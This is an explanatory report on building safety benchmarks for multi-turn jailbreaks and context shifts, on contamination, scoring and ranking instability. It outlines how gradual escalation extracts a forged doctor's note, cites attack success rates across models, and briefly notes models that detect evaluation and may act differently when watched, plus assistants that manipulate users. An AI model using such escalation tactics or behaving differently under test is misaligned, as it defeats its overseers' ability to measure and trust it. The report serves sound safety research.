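# Designing safety benchmarks for multi-turn manipulation and protecting them from contamination

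## What the benchmarks test and how publication can spoil them

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with fraud, violence and weapons, among other things. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways around these refusals. A safety benchmark is a standard test of how well the refusals hold up. It has test items, a procedure for putting them to a model and a rule for scoring the replies. Early benchmarks sent one harmful request at a time. Newer ones apply pressure over a whole conversation, or change the setting around a request to see whether the model still refuses. Publishing a benchmark lets others check and reuse it, but also adds its contents to the pool of text that developers use to train the next models, which makes a good score harder to interpret.

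In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot for a doctor's note from a made-up clinic, to show an employer after a day at the beach. The chatbot refuses because the note would be a forgery. The person then asks what a doctor's note normally contains, and gets a sensible answer. Next they ask for a blank layout, then for the layout with sample details filled in, and finally for the sample name and date to be replaced with their own. None of the later requests looks very harmful by itself, but together they give the person the note that the chatbot refused to write.

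Now the same person opens a new conversation and asks directly for the forged note, but in Portuguese or through an assistant built into the company's office software. Neither the language nor the software makes the forgery more acceptable, so the answer should be the same, but it may differ.

The slow route to the note is an example of multi-turn manipulation, an attempt over several messages to lead a model into something it would refuse if asked directly. The Portuguese request is an example of a context shift, a change in what surrounds a request (role, language, stated purpose, earlier conversation, tools) that should not change whether the model may help. The target model is the chatbot under test. The attacker writes the user's side of the conversation and can be a person, a fixed script or another language model. A judge, which can be a person or a model, reads the responses and decides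 whether any broke the rule under test.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the single-message version of this formally. Given a harmful goal G, the attacker looks for a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) is true, where LLM(P) is the target model's response. In a conversation, the attacker sends a series of messages instead of one prompt, and can write each after reading the last reply. Real benchmark conversations follow much the same pattern as the doctor's note. In one from *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics for Japanese-language models, the target model scores 10 out of 10 for safety on a harmless opening question, then meets a more ambiguous framing, and by the third message fails to refuse an openly harmful request and scores 1.

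The main result is usually an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test goals, or of attempts, on which the judge finds that the attack worked. The choice of unit can change the result considerably. If an attacker makes five attempts at each of 100 goals, and 60 of the 500 attempts succeed, spread over 30 goals, the ASR is 30% by goal and 12% by attempt. The ASR also depends on the judge, which is why *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns against treating a low score under one evaluator as a guarantee of safety.

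This report covers tests of whether models can be manipulated, but a neighbouring literature uses "manipulation" for what models do to people. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this second kind. One language model plays a user with a given personality and weak spots, the model under test plays the assistant for four turns, and a judge rates the assistant on 15 tactics such as emotional blackmail and false urgency. The set-up resembles a multi-turn jailbreak test, with a simulated user, several turns and a judge, but a bad result means that the assistant manipulated the user. A model could do well on *CogManip* and still be manipulated into writing the doctor's note.

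### Benchmarks, red teaming and monitoring

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, describes a traditional benchmark as a fixed test set that people reuse so that their results stay comparable. The review also shows the drawback of a fixed set. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test only risks that their makers had defined in advance, while two look for failures that nobody had foreseen.

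Red teaming is an open search for unforeseen failures, in which testers can change course as they learn about the system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Microsoft. When newer models seemed as if they might be more persuasive than older chatbots, the red team worked out what a scammer could do with one and built a demonstration that talked to its victims aloud. A benchmark would not have led the team to this scam, because benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already described. Once a red team has described a new harm, other people can build a benchmark for it.

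Red teaming is hard to repeat. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the results, and a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. A clean benchmark result has limits too, but they are easier to calculate. If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 independent requests will miss it about 99 times out of 100. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the general limit and applies it to eight evaluation suites, finding them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

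In multi-turn testing, an attacker model that writes each message in response to the last reply does some red teaming every time the benchmark runs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated methods of this sort blur the distinction between benchmarking and red teaming. Official guidance has not settled it either. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, classes refusal testing as red teaming even when it is fully automated, and leaves it out of scope. In practice, it makes sense to call a test a benchmark if another laboratory could run the same goals with the same attacker, judge, and limits on turns and retries, and get a comparable result.

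Production monitoring begins once real people use the system. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation as monitoring. They argue that it is needed because tests before release mostly run in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce everything users will do. They also cite models that detected they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that these models behave differently in ordinary use. Monitoring might catch that difference. But nobody can easily rerun last month's traffic on a competitor's model, so comparing two models on the same test still requires a benchmark.

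### From single prompts to conversations

The benchmarks that established the usual format date from 2023 and 2024, and all of them test one prompt at a time. AdvBench, published by Zou and colleagues in 2023, is a list of 520 harmful instructions. HarmBench, published by Mazeika and colleagues in 2024, provides a common framework for comparing automated attacks and models' refusals, with specialised classifiers to judge the responses. JailbreakBench, published by Chao and colleagues the same year, pairs each of 100 harmful goals with an acceptable request on the same topic to show whether a model refuses too readily. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a question about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations.

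These sets overlap. Chao and colleagues took 18% of their harmful goals from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and the competition that preceded it, so a model trained on the older lists has already been trained on part of the newer one.

Early multi-turn sets used short dialogues. According to a table in *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), SC-Safety (2023) has two turns per dialogue, CoSafe (2024) has three, and RED QUEEN (2024) has three to five. CoSafe and RED QUEEN each use a single attack method. SafeDialBench has 4,053 dialogues of 3 to 10 turns, in Chinese and English, and uses seven methods. *MultiBreak* (2026) still describes existing multi-turn sets as either small extensions of single-turn ones or synthetic collections with limited coverage. *MT-JailBench* (2026) is designed to find out which parts of an attack, and which choices in the experiment, produce the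 reported success rates. It is intended for controlled comparison, not as an absolute measure of safety.

The 2023 and 2024 collections are no longer good evidence about a current model, but researchers still use them. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) treats AdvBench and HarmBench as established benchmarks, and combines AdvBench's 520 instructions with six known jailbreaks to get 3,120 test prompts. Not all new benchmarks test conversations, either. The industry consortium MLCommons released the first complete version of its own benchmark in October 2026, and it covers only single-turn attacks, as Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explain in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They gave 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), first plainly and then disguised, and the share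 of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

### Openness against secrecy

JailbreakBench and the MLCommons benchmark take opposite positions on what to publish. Chao and colleagues built JailbreakBench because nobody could reproduce earlier work, in which researchers withheld their attack prompts, used closed code, or tested commercial systems that later changed. So they publish everything: the goals, the judge's instructions, and a growing archive of successful attack prompts and the responses to them. Within two months of the preliminary release, other researchers were using the material, including the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5. Chao and colleagues intended this reuse, but it also gave the test items to a company whose models the benchmark tests. This isn't evidence that Google trained on them, but it shows how quickly published test items can reach a developer who could.

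Maple and colleagues argue that developers can train against open prompts and optimise against open judges, which raises scores without making the model more robust. Open attack prompts also help people who want to misuse a model. MLCommons therefore publishes its method, its classification of attacks, its scoring rubric and its judge's measured error rates, but withholds the attacks, the disguised prompts, the code and the judge's inner configuration. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see the full record under controlled conditions.

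Both sides have a point, but secrecy makes results harder to check than it may seem. Maple and colleagues report that their automated judge tends to mark safe responses as unsafe and that its error rate is still above target. If the benchmark were open, a sceptical reader could rejudge the transcripts. Because it is private, that reader has to rely on the auditors, and the review of the attack implementations so far has come from one of the consortium's own member organisations. A private test set also prevents only some of the ways a score can go wrong.

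### Training against attacks and training on the test

Contamination means that test information reaches a model and lets it score well without the ability or disposition being tested. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates this with two students who both get 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. Under the paper's definition, prior access counts as contamination only when it lets the system reach the score by some means other than the claimed capability, a condition that matters a great deal for safety.

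That condition is fairly easy to apply in mathematics. The claim is that the model can work out the answer, and memorising it is plainly another way to get it right. Changing the numbers is a natural check, because a model that memorised the answer may well repeat it instead of working out the new one. Angulo and colleagues cite a subtler case, in which models that score highly on newly written word problems often fail once someone renames the people in them, alters the figures or adds an irrelevant clause.

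Refusals are harder to check this way. The right response to almost every harmful item is to decline or give a safe partial answer, so changing the item's details doesn't change the right response. Developers should also train against any working attack they learn of. Leaving out a known jailbreak would be negligent, so training on it isn't cheating in the way that drilling pupils on the actual exam paper is.

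*TRACE* (2026) is a good example of legitimate training on attacks, which is not in itself contamination. It collected about 4,000 adversarial conversations from five known multi-turn attack frameworks, added 3,000 harmless ones (600 of them on sensitive subjects), and trained a small open model to weigh the course of the conversation before each response. Across seven multi-turn benchmarks, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 14.5%, compared with 74.9% for the undefended model and 31.4% for the strongest rival defence. The more the attacks in those benchmarks differ from those in the five frameworks, the stronger the evidence that the model resists manipulation in general, but an average over all seven benchmarks does not show how much they differ.

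Whether training on a benchmark's prompts is a problem depends on what the developer claims. If the claim is only that the model now refuses those prompts, the training is fine and the score is accurate. If the claim is that the model resists multi-turn manipulation, the gain has to extend to attacks the model has not seen. For example, a model trained on the exact doctor's note conversation from earlier will probably refuse it next time. To test whether the gain extends further, the developer can try to get a forged landlord's reference through different steps. The developer can also test a clinic manager's request for a blank template, because a model can pass both forgery tests by avoiding anything that looks like official paperwork.

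Something like that may already be visible in the MLCommons results. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones, and Maple and colleagues don't know why. The models may be robust, they may have failed to understand the disguised prompts, or the judge may have erred. They may also have reacted to the prompt's resemblance to a jailbreak and paid little attention to the request itself. Training on published attacks could teach a model to do this, which would improve its score.

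Writing new test items is the obvious remedy, but models may score lower on them simply because they are harder. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrail models, which screen prompts on behalf of a chatbot, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Every guardrail did worse on the new prompts, and one fell from 64.8% accuracy to 24.1%. The paper attributes this to severe overfitting to public benchmarks and possibly contamination. But the public prompts were openly harmful, while the purpose of the new ones was hidden in context, which probably made them harder for any model, whether or not it had been trained on the public ones. The comparison cannot establish how much of the 40-point drop came from prior exposure and how much from the difficulty of the new prompts.

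## Deciding what to measure

A developer who calls a model "robust to manipulation" hasn't yet said anything that a test could disprove. The phrase leaves out what the user wanted, how long they kept trying and what would have counted as giving in. Before writing any test items, the designers of a benchmark need a claim that could turn out to be false. For example:

*An ordinary user of the public chat service, sending up to ten messages, can get a usable forgery from the model for at most 5% of the documents tested, in English or Portuguese, on the chat website or in an office assistant.*

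A definition of what to measure specifies the harm, the user's access, the length of the conversation, the permitted context shifts and the behaviour that counts as failure. If any of these is vague, the score is hard to interpret.

The choice of which harm to measure matters because some categories are much better defined than others. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran 13 open models through five benchmarks of harmful requests, all of which take their categories from AI companies' usage policies. The benchmarks ranked the models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. A claim about "privacy" therefore needs to state what the term covers.

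How people access a model matters because the chat service may add filters and instructions that are absent when a programmer connects to the model directly. Anyone who can download a model can also retrain it until it stops refusing. A result for the chat service doesn't cover direct connections or retrained models.

Even the length of a conversation is ambiguous, because researchers count turns differently. *SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) counts a message and its reply as one turn. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) counts each side's message separately, so its 101-turn conversations each contain 51 replies from the model.

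The definition of failure can matter most. ForbiddenQuestions, one of the benchmarks Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested, counts almost any answer as a failure, and its scorer marked 97% of the models' responses to its prompts as unsafe. JailbreakBench's scorer, which checks for specific harmful details, marked about 12% of the same responses as unsafe. In the doctor's note example, the designers have to decide whether a blank layout counts as a failure or only the finished note does.

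Designers also have to decide how to score agents that attempt harm but lack the skill to complete it. The AgentHarm benchmark gives AI agents harmful multi-step tasks and scores how much of each task they complete. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that this score doesn't count refusals separately. An agent that tries to commit fraud and fails can therefore look as safe as one that refuses.

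Most benchmarks leave several of these decisions unstated. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% focus heavily on predefined risks, only 34% say which risks they leave out, 68% use only isolated, single-turn exchanges, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. A pass/fail rate gives a blank letterhead and a finished forgery the same weight. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels. They coded the benchmarks by hand and call the exact counts indicative, but a few coding errors would not explain gaps this large.

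### Context shifts and matched pairs

The permitted context shifts need the most care, because a change of setting sometimes makes a request acceptable. Here are the five kinds, applied to the forged doctor's note.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Role | The user says they are a nurse, but the clinic is still made up. |
| Language | The user asks in Portuguese instead of English. |
| Stated purpose | The user says the note is for a friend who really was ill. |
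| Earlier conversation | The request comes after a long chat about holiday plans. |
| Tools | The assistant can save the note as a finished document. |

The note is a forgery in every row, so the model should always refuse. If the user managed a real clinic and wanted a blank template, the model could help, and the item would test something different.

People can disagree about whether a model's behaviour is a failure. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites a test called IatroBench, in which five models gave less information about a clinical case when a patient asked than when a physician did. Someone who thinks patients deserve the same information would call that a failure, but others might call it good judgement on the grounds that physicians can use the information more safely. The designers need to settle this before they see the results, or they will be tempted to choose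 the interpretation that suits them.

To measure the effect of a shift, the designers need a matched pair, meaning two versions of a test that differ in only one way. If the request is for a doctor's note in the English version and a landlord's reference in the Portuguese version, a difference in the results could come from the language or from the document. Some mismatches are harder to spot than this one.

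Gringras gave six models questions on bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. Two of the scaffolds made almost no difference on average. The third, map-reduce, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. It splits a question into pieces, gives them to several copies of the model and merges the answers.

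The splitting step had dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the copies were answering open questions instead. The apparent drop in safety may therefore come from the change in format rather than from delegation. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between the two formats changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on three of the benchmarks. That comparison also changed the scoring method, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones.

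The average also hid large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A benchmark that reported only the average effect of a context shift could miss both changes.

### A benchmark with 200 goals

Suppose that a team builds a benchmark around 200 harmful goals, one of which is to get the forged doctor's note. The team tests each goal in three forms:

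1. as a direct request in a single message;
2. as a multi-turn conversation in which the attacker can send up to ten messages;
3. as a multi-turn conversation with the same attacker and the same limit, but in a changed setting. Each of the five kinds of context shift applies to 40 of the goals.

Each goal also has a harmless twin, an acceptable request that resembles it. The twin of the forged note is the clinic manager's request for a blank template. The twins go through the same three forms, which makes 1,200 tests for each model. The results for one model might look like this (the numbers are invented):

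| | Direct request | Multi-turn | Multi-turn, changed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals on which the attack worked, of 200 | 6 | 40 | 58 |
| Harmless twins the model helped with, of 200 | 190 | 184 | 150 |

Comparing the first two columns shows what the conversation adds. The ASR by goal rises from 3% to 20%, although some of the increase may come from the attacker having more attempts. Because both columns use the same goals, the team can see which ones changed. The attacker may have succeeded on 38 goals only in conversation and on 4 only with direct requests.

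Once a conversation is under way, the setting adds another 9 points, as the second and third columns show. This comparison can't show whether the setting would have weakened the model's response to a direct request. To test that, the team would need a fourth form, the direct request in the changed setting. The results for each kind of shift are also coarse, since one goal out of 40 changes the result by 2.5 points.

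The twins show whether the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the changed setting, this model complies with more harmful requests and refuses more harmless ones, so it has become worse at distinguishing them rather than simply more permissive.

### Why refusing everything must not win

A model that refuses everything would have an ASR of 0% in all three forms, so it would rank first on a benchmark without harmless twins, despite being useless.

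Adding harmless items does not solve this if the scoring formula largely ignores them. Wang and colleagues found an example in R-Judge, which asks models to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, and its F1 is

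2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

That beats five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. In the 200-goal benchmark, where half the requests are harmful, a model that refused everything would get an F1 of 0.667. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on harmful and harmless items, would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

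Reporting the two rates separately, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does, is clearer still. The Beam model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. However, every multi-turn conversation in that test contained at least one harmful turn, so the results can't show how Beam treats someone whose whole conversation is harmless. For this reason, the twins in the 200-goal benchmark need their own conversations.

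The twins also have to be hard enough. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models on public test sets and found that the classic sets for needless refusal were close to saturated, so they leave little room to tell models apart. A request for a birthday card would be a poor twin for the forged note because almost any model would help with it.

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) built multi-turn twins on a larger scale. Their benchmark, CarryOnBench, starts with 398 queries that sound harmful but come from users with acceptable aims. For example, one user asks how to impersonate a celebrity online and turns out to be taking a marketing course. For each query, they drew up a checklist of the harmless information the user needs, leaving out anything that could help with misuse. A model therefore earns credit only for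 information that would be fine to give even to an attacker who claims to be taking the same course.

They tested 14 models in four conditions:

| Condition | Share of the checklist fulfilled, across models |
|---|---|
| The query alone | 10.5% to 37.6% |
| The query with its purpose stated at once | about 25% to 72% |
| A conversation in which the user clarifies the purpose | 37.0% to 75.2% |
| A conversation in which the user only objects, rephrases or makes small talk | 15.3% to 49.6% |

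The first two conditions differ only in the user's stated purpose. The difference in their results shows that the models had much of the information but withheld it because they misread the user. The last two conditions separate the effect of clarification from the effect of a longer conversation. Both kinds of conversation also made the models' worst replies more harmful. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the average harm score rose from 1.5 to 3.9 out of 5 with clarification and to 3.3 without it, so most of the increase cannot be due to the user's explanation. Without the fourth condition, the whole increase could easily have been attributed to that explanation.

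### Evidence from longer conversations

Studies fairly consistently find that safety falls as conversations get longer, but few isolate the effect of length. Salmani and Lewis tried to hold everything else fixed. They gave three open models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building a weapon, and had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pressing. An automated classifier judged every reply. It rated 85% to 100% of first replies as safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies.

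These percentages describe replies at a given point in a conversation. They aren't attack success rates, because a conversation could produce an unsafe reply early on and a safe one at the end. The experiment ran 2,500 long conversations per model and request, but its scope is narrow because it used only two starting requests. The results also can't rank the three models. Each model faced a copy of itself, and a weaker model may also have been a weaker attacker.

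The simulated users' messages generally became safer as the conversations went on, while the models' replies became less safe. If a model responded only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer too. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make later ones more likely. They acknowledge that the classifier may have rated messages as safe when they pursued the harmful goal indirectly.

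SafeMT covers far more requests. Zhu and colleagues turned 2,000 harmful queries, each with an image, into dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns. The attack success rate against GPT-4o was 15.4% for the single query, 35.8% at two turns and 50.8% at eight. The whole rise can't be attributed to length, because the dialogues also use jailbreak methods such as role play, which the single queries lack. More than half of the rise occurs between the single query and two turns, where at least the length and the use of these methods both change. The further 15-point rise between two and eight turns is better evidence about length, because the dialogues at both lengths use these methods.

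Models can also get worse over a conversation when nobody is seeking anything harmful. In *Stop Listening to Me!*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) presented the possible answers to clinical questions over several turns instead of all at once. Across 17 models, this led to average drops of up to 30% in accuracy and in the ability to abstain when the suggested answers were wrong. A model that gives in after ten messages may therefore generally struggle with long conversations. The multi-turn twins also help detect this, because a model that is losing track will probably handle them badly as well.

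### Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models

The best-known recent comparison of single prompts with conversations comes from the technology company Cisco. In May 2026, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, reported results for 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. These are some of the results:

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
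|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate (ASR) of the 15 models, although its single-turn ASR was more than ten times that of Claude Opus 4.5. Ranking the two by single-turn ASR would therefore have put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead, reversing their multi-turn order.

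The result is striking, but it does not come from matched pairs. Conley and Chang do not say that the single prompts and the multi-turn attacks pursue the same goals, and their breakdowns suggest otherwise. The top single-turn failure categories are hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories include murder and the extraction of hidden instructions. The Nova models may resist multi-turn attacks unusually well, or the single-turn topics may have been harder for them. The comparison between the two Grok settings is much cleaner because it uses the same model and tests and changes only the reasoning mode.

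The unit also needs checking, because the ASR is the share of attacks that worked, and the 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, about 4.8 in each. It is unclear whether the attacks in a conversation are separate attempts or successive messages. If the attacks and conversations are spread evenly over the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.5 received about 466 attacks in 97 conversations, and about 52 of them worked. Those 52 could fall in anywhere from 11 to 52 conversations, so the model's ASR by conversation could be anywhere from about 11% to 54%. Comparing its published ASR of 11.16% with an ASR by goal from another benchmark would be a mistake.

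Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI security, says the study informs products such as its AI Defense, and concludes that companies need protection outside the model itself. The figures still deserve attention, but they would be more convincing if someone else reproduced them. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the numbers are more useful for designing tests than for deciding what to buy.

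### Safetywashing and unstable rankings

Even a carefully matched test could measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks mostly reward models for being more capable. They combined each model's results on standard knowledge and reasoning tests into one capability score, then checked how closely the ranking on each safety benchmark followed the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

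Many of the correlations were high, including 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Ren and colleagues warned of what they called safetywashing, in which a developer could build a larger model and present the resulting rise in scores like this as progress on safety.

Jailbreak tests were an exception. On three sets of attacks using goals from HarmBench, Ren and colleagues found correlations with capability of −28% to −43%, so the more capable models of the time were, if anything, somewhat easier to jailbreak. Conley and Chang criticise HarmBench and other single-turn benchmarks, and add that many safety benchmarks track capability. That second criticism doesn't fit the HarmBench attacks Ren and colleagues tested, so the case for multi-turn testing has to rest on other evidence.

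In 2026, Wang and colleagues found that how strongly a benchmark's scores correlate with capability depends on how it turns answers into a score. For the same models and answers on R-Judge, balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of only 0.16.

They also compared how R-Judge, AgentHarm and a third benchmark ranked the same 18 models. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it correctly labeled only 4% of the harmless records as safe. It may be a weak model that is bad at carrying out harmful tasks and labels nearly every record unsafe, but a buyer who saw only the AgentHarm score might think it the safest of the 18.

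Small samples can make such patterns look stronger than they are. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it vanished with 18. The same caution applies to *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), which found that rankings of how readily models manipulate others barely agreed from one task to the next. The average correlation was 0.055, but the study ranked only six models.

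Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. To save computing, they included only single-turn tests, so their result doesn't show whether multi-turn benchmarks agree any better.

The disagreement is most serious for models in the middle of the ranking. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell combined each benchmark's prompts with the other benchmarks' scorers, the safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks. Those in the middle moved around, and one model adapted for finance shifted nine places out of 13. Even an imperfect benchmark can probably identify a very unsafe model. Choosing between two ordinary models is harder, and a single overall score is a poor basis for it. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a combined score across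 his four benchmarks at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.879. This is a good reason for the 200-goal benchmark to publish all six results in the table instead of averaging them.

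## Building the test conversations

The 200-goal benchmark allows the attacker ten messages per conversation. The team can script these messages in advance, pay people to write them while talking to each model, or have a second model write each one after reading the target model's last reply. The team can also take real conversations and have the target model write a new final answer.

| Source | What another team can repeat | Realism | Main cost | Typical failure |
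|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Every user message, word for word | Low once the target departs from the expected replies | Writing and review, mostly paid once | Later messages refer to things the target never wrote |
| Human testers | The goals and instructions | High, because people improvise | Skilled labour for every model tested | Results depend on who did the testing |
| Adaptive model | The goals, the attacker model and its settings | Moderate, with artificial details | Computing for every run | Each target gets a different conversation |
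| Real conversations, new last answer | The conversation up to the last answer | High for ordinary use | Access to chats, and large samples | Few users are manipulating the model |

### Scripts and borrowed histories

A script for the forged doctor's note could fail at the third message. Suppose the team wrote it while talking to a model that supplied a blank layout, so the third message asks for sample details in "the layout above". If a new target refuses to draw up the layout, the script still sends that message. The target asks which layout the user means, and the judge records a safe reply. A real person would have tried a different approach and might have got the note.

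A live attacker pursuing goal G writes message number i as

xᵢ = A(G, x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁),

where the x's are the user's messages and the y's are the target's replies. A script keeps the x's that fitted one model's replies and sends them to models that reply differently.

*MultiBreak* provides some evidence of this. It sends the same prepared messages to every target, and GPT-4.1-mini rated how naturally the conversations flowed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.947 when GPT-4.1-mini was also the target, but 0.706 when the target was Llama 3.1 8B, which tends to give short refusals that end the discussion. GPT-4.1-mini may have given higher ratings to conversations containing its own replies, so the prepared messages may not account for the whole gap.

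SafeDialBench, by Cao and colleagues, uses recorded conversations in which both sides are fixed. Annotators started with one of 22 scenarios, one of seven attack methods and one of six safety dimensions (fairness, legality, morality, aggression, ethics and privacy). They played the user against GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM, writing each message after reading the model's last reply. Using three models made the wording more varied, with 98% of two-word sequences distinct in a mixed sample, compared with 84% to 97% for the individual models. To test another model, the benchmark gives it the recorded dialogue as its history and scores its answers.

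Every message now makes sense, but the target has to continue from replies it never wrote. A model that would have refused to draw up the layout may receive a history in which it appears to have done so. If earlier concessions make later ones more likely, as Salmani and Lewis suggest, this history makes the model more likely to fail even though it conceded nothing itself. Similarly, a refusal in the history could make a weak model more likely to refuse. SafeDialBench therefore measures how a model continues a given conversation rather than how easily a user could bring it to that point.

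With one of the attack methods, safety scores fell markedly after the fourth turn. Concessions in the recordings might explain this, as might the annotators' practice of moving from broad questions to specific ones. The target's own concessions can't, because the conversation history came from the recordings.

Scripts also go out of date. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined a fixed test from February 2024 that measures whether models wrongly back down when a user challenges them. Within a year, new models had near-perfect scores, but attackers trained against those models could still make them fail. Huang and colleagues conclude that the failures had moved to conversations the test didn't cover, though training on the public test could produce the same pattern.

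### Human testers

SafeDialBench's human testers produced a script. Having them talk to every model live would have solved the problem of the missing layout but cost much more. Huang and colleagues describe writing attacks by hand as expensive and slow. SafeDialBench needed about 15 annotators a day, and Cao and colleagues also provided mental health support because the work involves reading and writing harmful material.

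Another human-written set, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ, 2024), has only 537 conversations, but they range from 2 to 34 turns. *MultiBreak* replayed them against GPT-4.1-mini and compared them with three other older sets. With the safety classifier Llama Guard as the judge, MHJ's conversations worked on the first attempt 40.2% of the time, compared with 1.9% to 7.8% for the other sets. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rates were 70.1% for MHJ and 55.2% to 63.9% for the others. The human attacks did better with both judges, but the size of their lead depended heavily on the judge.

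Live testing is also hard to repeat. Another laboratory can copy the instructions but not the people, and testers improve with practice, so the last model they test may face a more skilled attacker than the first. Randomising the order of the models helps offset this practice effect. For a sizeable benchmark, human testers are probably better used on a small sample, to find out what the automated attacker misses.

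### Generated scripts and selection

*MultiBreak* replaces most of the human labour with a cycle of generation, filtering and retraining. It starts with 3,010 harmful goals and 2,201 multi-turn attacks from older datasets. A language model trained on those attacks writes new conversations of two to six user messages for each goal. Four open models respond, and two judge models grade the responses. A conversation enters the benchmark if it succeeds on at least 75% of the pairings of model and judge and still matches its goal. Another model rewrites conversations with mixed results, and the program discards the rest. The generator then trains on the successes and tries again on the remaining goals. The finished set has 10,389 conversations covering 2,665 goals.

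This filter raises the ASR by design, so the ASR on the finished set can't be used to estimate how often an average attack works. The filter can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each fail on 30 of 100 candidate conversations, with 10 in common. If the team keeps only the 30 that A fails on, A will fail on all 30 and B on 10, although the two models are equally robust.

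Selecting with four models instead of one reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The four came from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, and three of the five models in the main results are close relatives of Llama or Qwen. Whether those three look worse than the others depends on the judge. The two Qwen relatives had the highest ASRs under Llama Guard (83.3% and 81.1%), but under GPT-4o-mini the highest were those of the two unrelated models, GPT-4.1-mini (80.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (69.6%). These results neither establish nor rule out a bias against the relatives.

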